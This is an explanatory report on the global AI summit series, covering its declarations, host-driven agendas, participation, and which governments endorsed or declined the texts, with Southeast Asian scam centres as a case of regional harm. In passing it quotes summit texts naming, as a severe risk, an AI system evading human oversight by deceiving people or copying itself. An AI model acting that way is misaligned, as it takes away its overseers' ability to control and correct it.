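# How global AI summits treat safety concerns and regional harms

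## What are the global AI summits and what do they produce?

The global AI summits are meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with each other and with the companies that build it. The first was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Each of the four summits so far has produced a declaration, a joint text that governments endorse but that is not legally binding.

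A week after the Bletchley summit, a British minister reported in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit after a year. The Seoul summit was larger than planned. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an online session for leaders on the first day and an in-person meeting of ministers on the second.

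| Official name and place | Dates | Host | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 150 representatives; 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries |
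| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | 600,000 visitors; delegations from more than 100 countries |
| Geneva AI Summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Still to come |

The sizes are hard to compare. The Bletchley figure of 150, from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), covers government leaders and ministers, executives, academics and campaigners. The New Delhi figure, from Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), covers everyone who attended over six days, and the event included a trade exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. The Seoul participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) is probably incomplete, because it has 20 governments on it, but ministers from 27 endorsed a statement there.

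The summits' focus has changed with the host. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* lists the focus as existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. The Swiss have chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

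Other meetings have similar names. The AI for Good Global Summit belongs to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and is a separate event, although the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists it as running alongside the Geneva summit next June. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is also separate.

### The kinds of output and their legal force

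A declaration is a political promise. Other governments, the press and voters can hold an endorser to it, but no court can. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the European Commission told member governments the Paris summit's statements would be a "non-binding instrument". Officials nonetheless took the Paris text seriously enough to put it through a three-month procedure. The Commission announced its intention to endorse in November 2024 and obtained authority to negotiate in December. It then took drafts to a working party of national officials three times in January, and submitted the final version for approval on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

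The texts contain little that anyone could enforce. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments "resolve" to cooperate, to support a network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep talking. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024 but set no deadlines and assigned nobody to check progress. The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), commits its endorsers to even less. They mostly "take note" of initiatives such as a charter on access to AI resources and a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI, nearly all of which are labelled "voluntary". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the operational details thin, though perhaps inevitably so when so many governments have to agree.

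Sometimes leaders and ministers endorse separate texts. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a statement on the second, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders largely supported work already under way. The ministers took on the new and fairly specific task of developing shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards. Neither text is legally binding.

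The host alone writes a chair's summary, and nobody else endorses it. The UK could therefore include ideas in its Bletchley summary that are absent from the joint declaration. Several participants had suggested that voluntary commitments would need to be backed by law or regulation in due course. The summary also includes proposals that governments presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, and that AI in critical infrastructure have an "infallible off-switch". The UK government attached no names to these ideas, so no other government has to defend them or act on them. Such a summary creates obligations only for its author, and the UK made only a general commitment to take the summit's conclusions forward.

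Companies also make their own promises at the summits. At Bletchley the participating developers agreed to support independent testing of their next models. At Seoul 16 firms went further and adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations had joined by February 2025. These are public pledges that no regulator enforces. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The first of two company commitments made in New Delhi, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* describes it, is to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs,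 skills and productivity, which does not require firms to test their models for danger.

Summits can also commission research. All the countries at Bletchley welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK asked the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to lead it, advised by a panel that included representatives of the participating countries. An interim version came out as the Seoul summit began. The first full edition, titled International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, and a second appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Governments have no obligation to act on the report, so its influence depends on officials reading it and relying on it.

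New institutions have more substance, since a government can give them staff and a budget under its own law. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test advanced models and study their risks, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The British government welcomed "commitments" from companies to let the institute examine models before release, so access depended on the companies' consent. At Seoul, leaders agreed to link such institutes in a network. According to a UK government press release, members would share information about models and their risks, and would monitor particular "AI harms and safety incidents". The network has no authority over its members, who cooperate by choice.

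The summits also produce funding announcements. At Bletchley, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced £80 million for work on responsible AI in Africa. In Paris, President Macron said private pledges to the French AI sector came to nearly €110 billion. The New Delhi summit ended with more than $200 billion in investments from companies including the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, according to Asianet Newsable's *India AI Summit 2026* (2026). Such an announcement concerns only the investor who makes it, and it becomes enforceable when someone signs a contract or a parliament votes the funds. It need not be connected to the declaration that governments endorse the same week. A data centre, for example, may be very valuable to the country that gets it without addressing any of the risks on the summit's agenda.

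### Frontier AI, AI safety and regional harm

The early summit texts rely heavily on the term "frontier AI". In the Bletchley Declaration, governments defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the ...". They also included narrow AI systems, which are built for one kind of task, if their capabilities could cause harm. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's briefing, gives nearly the same definition for Seoul but leaves out narrow AI.

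The set of models this definition covers changes over time. A model at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the definition no longer covers it, however much damage people can still do with it. The Bletchley wording is also vague about narrow systems. It may or may not cover a tool that clones voices, and the governments gave no examples.

"AI safety" has had a narrow sense and a wide one. The narrow sense, which gave the first summit its name, covers severe harm from the most capable systems, whether because people misuse them deliberately or developers lose control of them. The Bletchley governments wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system does not do what its makers or users want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw a potential for "serious,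 even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, the ministers at Seoul gave more concrete examples. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists helping someone acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a system evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without human direction.

In the wide sense, safety includes everyday harms from AI systems of any capability, such as biased hiring tools, privacy breaches, fake videos of candidates and fraud. At Bletchley, governments called such risks "critically important" but placed them outside the part of the declaration on frontier AI. According to the chair's summary, some participants wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks, and views varied on which risks should come first.

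This disagreement is older than the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it through a decade of British policy, in which a small AI safety movement worried about severe harm from future systems while legislators concentrated on bias, privacy and the conduct of social media companies. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature", and suggested that Britain hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of the technology. The committee had the wide sense in mind, but by the time Britain held the Bletchley summit five years later, ChatGPT had arrived and the narrow sense had become prominent.

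Regional harm is a separate idea. It means damage that falls mainly on one part of the world, or takes a special form there because of local languages, institutions, poverty or crime. It can be mild or very severe. An engineered pandemic would threaten every country, so it is a natural subject for a global meeting. A regional harm may be a daily emergency for some of the governments attending and barely visible to the rest. The Bletchley text leaves some room for regional harms by allowing each country to classify risks according to "national circumstances".

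The scam centres of Southeast Asia are the test case. In these compounds, many of them in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, large numbers of workers defraud people over the internet. Traffickers lured some of the workers with false job offers and hold them by force. Even the narrow sense of AI safety could in principle include this fraud, because it is deliberate misuse. Whether it does depends on how advanced the AI has to be and whether many separate losses can add up to a severe harm.

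## Who decides what an AI summit discusses?

The host government mostly decides what an AI summit discusses. The series has no permanent secretariat to keep records, follow up promises and prepare the next agenda, so each host starts again with its own officials and interests. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) found that the main focus of each summit had largely followed the host's national priorities. One of the paper's lead authors, Henry de Zoete, ran the British government's work on the Bletchley summit as the prime minister's adviser on AI, and organisers of earlier summits joined a workshop for the paper.

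### How a subject reaches the programme

The process starts when a country offers to host, and no rules exist for choosing between offers. Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council, confirmed on 28 January 2026 that it wanted to hold a summit in Geneva. It had already prepared with India's help and secured the money, according to the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), but it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit three weeks later. President Guy Parmelin announced there that Switzerland was ready. Swissinfo (2026) reported that he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028.

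The host then picks a theme. This is probably the most important decision, because it affects which ministries and experts prepare for the summit and which subjects seem off topic. India made this decision early. According to *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the New Delhi summit's goals a year ahead, in Paris. Its author, Apar Gupta, is a lawyer and the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group.

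India then set up seven working groups, one for each of its themes. Each brought together governments, international organisations and experts to identify problems and share good practice, according to Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai*. The working group meeting in Chennai took place on 10 January 2026, five weeks before the summit opened. More than 100 countries engaged with the groups, but India chaired every group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. A country could raise its own concern in a group, but it needed the chairs to take it further.

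Hosts also consult people outside government. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, invited governments, universities, companies and charities anywhere in the world to hold "pre-summit events" between August 2025 and January 2026. It told them they could help shape the summit's "deliberations and outcomes", and offered official co-branding to the events it selected. The events had to fit themes India had already fixed and could not be fully virtual. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) described the summits' channels for participation as "often box-checking" in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, published by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big technology companies.

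Meanwhile, diplomats negotiate the declaration. Much of the work is done by "sherpas", the personal representatives of presidents and prime ministers. The timetable is tight, as the EU's last-minute work on the Paris text showed. A government that wants to add a subject has to raise it weeks in advance, persuade the host to include it, and get the other governments to leave it in. Since any of them can refuse to endorse the declaration, the easiest subjects to include are those that no government objects to.

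Finally, the organisers choose the sessions, which need not match the declaration that governments endorse. Several panels can discuss a subject that the declaration doesn't mention.

Online fraud could enter at any of these stages. A working group could adopt it, a government could propose a sentence about it, or a police force could organise a panel. But nearly all of these routes require the host's agreement, and outsiders can see little of how the host decides. Deshmukh and colleagues complained of "organizational opacity" and of an agenda that "bends erratically to the will of individual state and corporate actors".

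### What each host chose, and why

Britain chose the risks of frontier AI as its summit's theme. De Zoete also led the creation of the AI Safety Institute, so the theme matched something the government was already building. It also set the summit apart from existing forums. A new summit on AI ethics would have had many competitors, since the G7, the OECD and the UN all discussed AI in general, but Velasco and colleagues point out that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems.

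South Korea kept safety on the agenda and added two goals, with the Seoul Declaration calling for "safety, innovation and inclusivity". The declaration also called for national rules that work together across borders, as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Velasco and colleagues see Seoul as a precedent for a summit about the benefits of advanced AI as well as its dangers. The change was fairly small, perhaps because Britain was still co-chair and only six months had passed since the British summit. Seoul also gave France a safety item to discuss, whatever theme France preferred, because companies promised in Seoul to present their risk management frameworks at the next summit in Paris.

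France set a much wider agenda for the Paris summit, with five workstreams: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. It also opened working groups in the months before the summit and added outside events to the official programme. This brought in people who had no reason to attend a meeting on frontier models, including trade unionists and artists. Velasco and colleagues worried that this breadth would draw the summit series into older disputes, such as those over social media regulation, that an AI summit was unlikely to settle.

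The official theme did not always get the most attention, either. Public-interest AI was formally important in Paris, but Deshmukh and colleagues say the lasting news coverage was of President Macron boasting about French companies in the AI race.

India built its programme on three "sutras", a Sanskrit word for guiding principles, and seven "chakras", or wheels. The sutras were People, Planet and Progress. Each chakra had its own working group, and the themes were:

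- human capital
- inclusion
- safe and trusted AI
- resilience
- science
- democratising AI resources
- social good

PIB (2026), the Indian government's press office, stressed that this was the first summit of the series in the Global South, and the themes reflect the concerns of countries that want more access to AI. India also had national aims. In an earlier briefing, PIB expected the summit to help make India "a global hub" for developing and using AI. The government also hoped to "shape global AI norms while addressing local challenges", according to Lokmat Times' *‘India-AI Impact Summit’ to focus on 7 Chakras*.

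Critics read the themes less favourably. Gupta connects the Sanskrit vocabulary with the ruling party's Hindu nationalist politics. Deshmukh and colleagues thought the categories looked unfocused, though perhaps on purpose. India wanted to lead the Global South and offer an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches, while it still depended on large American technology companies for infrastructure. Broad themes make it easier to pursue conflicting aims, and they leave room for almost any subject. Fraud would have fitted reasonably well under "safe and trusted AI" or "resilience", but neither theme required anyone to discuss it.

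The summits' names changed in the same way. Bletchley was a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and New Delhi an "impact" summit, while Seoul's short title had no such word. Deshmukh and colleagues say that the original vision of a safety summit "has diluted over time". They have mixed views of that vision, since they think the early summits dealt with a narrow range of future risks, with little discussion of present ones such as job losses and children's safety online.

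The change was somewhat smaller than the titles suggest. Companies made their most specific safety promises at the Seoul summit, which didn't have "safety" in its name, and one of the India summit's seven working groups covered safety. Even so, safety went from the whole subject in 2023 to one of seven themes in 2026. The summit programmes don't show whether governments and companies kept working on safety elsewhere.

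### Who organised the sessions in New Delhi

Gupta tried to measure who controlled the New Delhi programme by analysing its 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them. These included the national technology ministry, the IndiaAI Mission and the IT departments of states such as Goa, Odisha and Telangana. Multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%, leaving about a quarter for everybody else. Gupta concluded that the government, the technical and academic institutions aligned with it, and large technology companies had the power to set the agenda.

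Gupta also searched the programme for keywords. He reports that words such as "innovation", "growth", "productivity" and "infrastructure" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "accountability", "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the high-level plenaries. The leading companies had a CEO Roundtable, but he found no session of similar prestige for labour leaders or human rights groups.

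These figures are useful but rough. Gupta calls the word search "a rough keyword analysis" and gives no counts for individual words. His article appeared on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened, so it describes the planned programme. His percentages depend on how he classified events with several organisers, which he does not explain. He also compares words unevenly, because he looked for business terms across the agenda but reports the absence of rights terms specifically from plenary titles. A panel with "growth" in its title may still have discussed discrimination at length. Gupta is also a critic of the Indian government and was making a case against the summit. His main finding is still plausible, since one would expect a host government to organise much of its own event.

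Gupta gives no figure for sessions on fraud or cybercrime, and one cannot be calculated from his percentages, because a government department or a bank might well organise a panel on scams. Counting such panels properly would mean reading each event's description as well as its title, since speakers can discuss fraud at length in a session on digital payments, identity checks or fake videos. It would also mean separating sessions about stopping fraud from sales presentations by companies with fraud-detection software.

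### Could somebody other than the host set the agenda?

Velasco and colleagues published their proposals shortly before the Paris summit, when the series was still small enough to redesign. They compared four ways of setting an agenda.

| Option | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-led agenda (the current system) | Each host chooses the topics and the intended results | Clear ownership, and freedom to respond to urgent concerns | Topics change from year to year, and unfinished work may lapse |
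| Parallel workstreams | Business, civil society and other groups prepare recommendations alongside the government talks | More voices and more specialist knowledge | Expensive to coordinate, and groups may work in isolation |
| Coordinated succession | Three successive hosts agree an 18-month framework | Continuity, and a predictable direction | Larger countries may dominate, and each host has less freedom |
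| Steering committee | An international committee sets priorities across several summits | Long-term coherence | Members may struggle to agree, or one interest may capture the committee |

All of these ideas have precedents. The G20 group of large economies uses parallel workstreams, and France did something similar for the Paris summit. The idea of three successive hosts comes from the EU, where governments take turns chairing the Council and plan in groups of three. The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched in 2018, has used a steering committee. Velasco and colleagues warn that outside members of such a committee can become "merely token participants".

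Their own recommendation combines several of these options, and its main feature is splitting the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, roughly what the Bletchley governments called frontier AI. Its members would be a small group of countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation, and the leading AI companies would take part, possibly as observers. A committee of Track 1 countries would set the track's agenda and keep a multi-year plan. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public and how it affects society more widely. The host would set the agenda for Track 2. Previous, current and future hosts would work together, and Track 1 countries would select each host two years ahead.

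The reasoning is that small groups agree more easily on something definite, while large groups have more legitimacy, and one meeting can have both advantages if it separates the two groups. Under the proposal, the host would still have the final word on what its summit produces, since a president or prime minister who can shape a summit is more likely to put effort into it. Velasco and colleagues credit the early summits' success partly to such effort, and they fear that a rigid structure would discourage it. They also concede that a special track for advanced AI "may also create artificial divisions".

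The division would be awkward for a regional harm like the scam centres. The paper's provisional list for Track 1 has fifteen countries and the EU. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country on it, although Indonesia and the Philippines both attended the Bletchley summit. Only Track 1 countries could host, so Singapore would be the region's only possible host. Velasco and colleagues advise governments to concentrate their declarations on Track 1. They say that some subjects, such as general problems of cybersecurity and manipulated content, go beyond advanced AI, but they treat the question of how advanced AI might worsen those problems separately. Track 1 could therefore cover fraud that depended on the newest models, but fraud with cheaper tools would have to go into Track 2, if that year's host wanted it.

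Because the host sets the agenda under the current system, a single determined government can make a neglected subject the theme of a summit without first persuading a committee, an advantage the paper does not discuss. A Southeast Asian host could do this for scam centres, but the next host could drop the subject a year later. If a committee set the agenda several years ahead, it would be harder to get fraud onto it, but also harder to drop it afterwards.

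The proposal has thirty authors, including two from Google DeepMind, which would probably gain a place in Track 1, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the summits' scientific report on advanced AI. Others work at universities and institutes in China, Canada and elsewhere, and the paper notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation. Many of them study advanced AI for a living, so it is unsurprising that they want the series to concentrate on it. But their criticism of the host-led system does not depend on that preference, because someone who wanted the summits to work steadily on fraud would also object to an agenda that changes every year.

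Governments have since adopted parts of the idea informally. France made India co-chair of the Paris summit, India helped Switzerland prepare, and Switzerland intends to work with the United Arab Emirates. The next two hosts now know their dates well in advance. But Switzerland's cabinet set the theme for its own summit, much as Britain, France and India had set theirs.

### What Switzerland has announced for 2027

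The Swiss consulted people before settling their summit's theme. On 1 April 2026 two Swiss organisations, the AI conference GenAI Zürich and the peace foundation ICT4Peace, held an invitation-only roundtable with two ambassadors from the government's summit team. They also collected 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. The two organisations published the results in *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026).

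Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but do not carry them out. They wanted a few practical products instead, such as audit templates and pilot projects. They also asked repeatedly for transparency about who sets the agenda, how organisers select participants, and what happens to the suggestions they receive. The subjects raised most often were trustworthy digital infrastructure that does not depend on a few dominant suppliers, and the effect of AI on security, human rights and the laws of war, including military uses and surveillance. Some submissions mentioned deepfakes, but fraud was not among the main priorities.

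This was not a representative survey, and the questions steered the answers. Thomas Schneider, one of the two ambassadors, suggested that the summit's focus should build on "the particularities and strengths of Switzerland" and asked contributors what those were. They named neutrality, reliable institutions, good universities and Geneva's humanitarian organisations. This is a sensible way to find subjects a host can handle well, but it is not designed to identify the AI harms that are worst for people elsewhere.

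The Swiss Federal Council decided the strategic direction for the 2027 Geneva summit on 12 August. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and there are two priorities: AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate to coordinate the preparations. The department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the work with the foreign and economic ministries. According to the council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors' money will not influence the official agenda or the political results. This promise is valuable because Gupta described business groups as both sponsors and "intellectual architects"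 of the New Delhi summit, but it does not stop companies from influencing the agenda in other ways.

Swiss officials chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to convey inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). But Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, told a business forum in Bern in September that the most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, as Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported. He expects business and research to supply the "innovation" half of the theme. The "trust" half is mainly the state's responsibility, through international cooperation on regulatory questions that no country can answer alone.

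Rösti had been more specific about dangers in July, when he spoke for a coalition of about forty countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, but not organised crime, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also said that Switzerland would use its summit to press for everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI.

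The programme is not final. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the framework as open to new developments, and is running preliminary events called "Road to Geneva" for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The early ones reflect Swiss concerns. A September gathering in Lausanne covered sovereignty, security and AI governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). A research centre at the Swiss technology institute EPFL planned a day-long event in November on how Switzerland could depend less on American and Chinese AI, according to C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026). Organisers can still announce events on the summit's website, so a Southeast Asian government or an anti-trafficking group could hold one on scam centres before June. It would still have to convince Gianotti and the Swiss government to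 include the topic in the main programme.

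## Who takes part, who signs and who stays away?

The host also decides whom to invite, and hosts have differed widely on who belongs at a summit. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported the plans for Britain's Bletchley summit a month beforehand. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped plan it, said attendance would be limited to around 100 because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. India, by contrast, opened its summit to the public.

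Attending a summit and endorsing its declaration are separate acts. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists New Zealand as a confirmed attendee, but New Zealand is not among the 28 countries named in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). It joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, according to the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*. Chile endorsed the declaration but is not on the attendee list, which dates from the day before the summit and may have missed a late arrival.

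It is hard to know why a government's name is missing from a declaration. The government may have objected to the text, its ministries may have been slow to approve it, or the host may never have asked it to sign.

### Whom the hosts invited

Britain listed 27 foreign governments as attendees, but some took part in more of the summit than others. China took part on the first day. Britain left China off its published list of "like-minded" participants for the senior meeting on the second day, and declined to say why. The Chinese science ministry then announced that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had also attended that meeting, although he did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, according to The Japan Times (2023).

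The Seoul summit had a similar division. CSIS found that the organisers reused the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that they invited the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia to the online leaders' session, along with the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD. The 27 countries that endorsed the ministers' statement the next day were nearly the same group as at Bletchley, without Brazil, China and Ireland but with Mexico and New Zealand added.

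Paris was much larger. The English text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers, 60 in all. The list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) also has 60 names. Some press counts were higher, such as the 64 in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Participants came from more than 100 countries, but many were researchers, executives or campaigners, so it does not follow that forty governments refused to sign.

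The New Delhi totals vary for a simpler reason: countries kept joining after the summit. On the last day, 21 February, India's technology minister announced 86 countries and two international organisations, or 88 endorsers in all, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The copy in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The fullest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, includes all three and Colombia, for a total of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, or 92 names.

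"86 countries" and "91 countries and organisations" were both correct when officials announced them. Some headlines described all 88 or 91 endorsers as countries, which overstates the number of countries by two.

### The refusals at Seoul and Paris

Only the governments in the leaders' session adopted the Seoul Declaration, and the hosts had not invited China to that session, although news reports often say that China refused to endorse the text. The ministers' statement is a better example of a refusal. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2024) lists China among the governments present but not among those that adopted the statement. *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) also reports that China joined the talks without signing,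 but gives no reason.

The texts suggest some possible reasons why China did not endorse the ministers' text at Seoul. The ministers said they were building on the priorities discussed on the first day, so China would have been endorsing the follow-up to a meeting that had excluded it. The leaders had also called for AI to "protect and promote democratic values", which is awkward language for Beijing. But this is guesswork, and China did endorse the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Some Chinese companies also took part at Seoul. Tencent joined the ministers' sessions, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was one of the 16 firms that adopted the safety commitments, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024).

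In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to endorse the summit text, while China endorsed it. Reuters reported that the US gave no immediate explanation. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and had cautioned other leaders against working with authoritarian regimes. Both warnings are consistent with refusing to join China in endorsing a text that called for more international governance. But Vance was making a general case about AI policy, and his speech is not an official explanation of the decision.

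A government spokesperson said Britain did not sign the declaration because it lacked practical clarity on global governance. The government also thought the declaration did too little about national security. The prime minister's spokesperson told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

Britain's complaint about clarity was reasonable. In the Paris text, governments called for "a global reflection" on a long list of questions and left much of the detail to the UN and other bodies. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no clearer about global governance and has very little on national security. If clarity on governance and attention to security had been firm conditions, Britain should have declined again. Perhaps the government had decided that staying out was worse than endorsing a weak text. Britain's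 choice matched that of the United States at both summits, but two summits are too few to show that one was following the other.

The American change is easier to understand. At New Delhi the US delegation cautioned against centralised global control of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle, and the declaration does not include any. Its initiatives are voluntary and it stresses respect for national sovereignty, so a government that dislikes international regulation gives up nothing by endorsing it. This probably helped India get the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine to endorse the same declaration. Indian officials contrasted their result with the lack of consensus in Paris, but they were asking governments to agree to less than they had been asked to in Paris.

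Other absences received less attention than those of the United States and the United Kingdom. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list. Nigeria endorsed the statements at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but is not on the New Delhi list. Any of these absences could be a quiet refusal or an administrative delay.

### Companies, researchers and campaigners

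Governments were a minority of the organisations at Bletchley. The attendee list has 40 companies and related bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and seven multilateral ones. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. Of the 40, 34 were technology companies. China's Alibaba and Tencent also attended.

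The civil society group included well-known critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, so Britain also invited people who did not share its view of the risks. Many others thought the guest list was too narrow. More than 100 organisations signed an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

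The list includes no bank, police agency or anti-trafficking charity, the organisations that deal with scam centres every day. Among the companies, universities and campaign groups listed, only the National University of Singapore is from Southeast Asia. These absences are understandable for a meeting about frontier AI, but they meant that few people in the room could have raised the subject of fraud from experience.

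The Seoul summit was smaller still, with only ten academic and civil society organisations invited, including Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Many more academics and civil society representatives may have come to Seoul that week, since South Korea held a separate AI Global Forum at the same venue on the second day.

France consulted widely before its summit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* counts more than 700 participants in the five working groups and 800 companies and civil society organisations that the organisers consulted. These are the host's own figures, and they don't show whether anyone's advice changed the declaration.

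New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and its 600,000 visitors far outnumbered those at the other three. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, welcomed this but argued that it hid "a more selective reality". They cited Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who said on a panel at the summit that the organisers had kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Alanoca and Okolo wrote that hers was the summit's only all-women panel, and that the organisers gave it the last session of the last day in a distant room.

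Nelson also objected to the summit's dates, which overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. These are among the most important dates of the year for hundreds of millions of people in Asia, including many in the countries nearest to India. Small charities and university researchers are more likely to stay at home during a holiday than governments, which can send an official if they have to.

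The event was open in some parts and exclusive in others. A student could walk around the exhibition or listen to a panel, which would have been impossible at Bletchley, but could not question a chief executive or a minister in the main sessions. Even a seat in those sessions might not have given campaigners much influence over the declaration, which diplomats had already negotiated. Gupta found that only about a quarter of the events on the programme lacked a government or business organiser, which is further evidence that getting into the building was not the main obstacle.

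Alanoca and Okolo note that critics have begun to organise their own events around the summits, such as AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium. A group working on scams could meet at one of these without the summit host's approval, though ministers may not come.

Geneva may be harder to reach than New Delhi. It is one of the world's most expensive cities, and visitors from many poorer countries need a visa to enter Switzerland. Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to give "meaningful support" to those who need it, and to choose dates that suit people from different regions. The June dates avoid both holidays that caused trouble in New Delhi.

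### Southeast Asia on the lists

Southeast Asia has eleven countries, and six of them have endorsed at least one of the summit texts.

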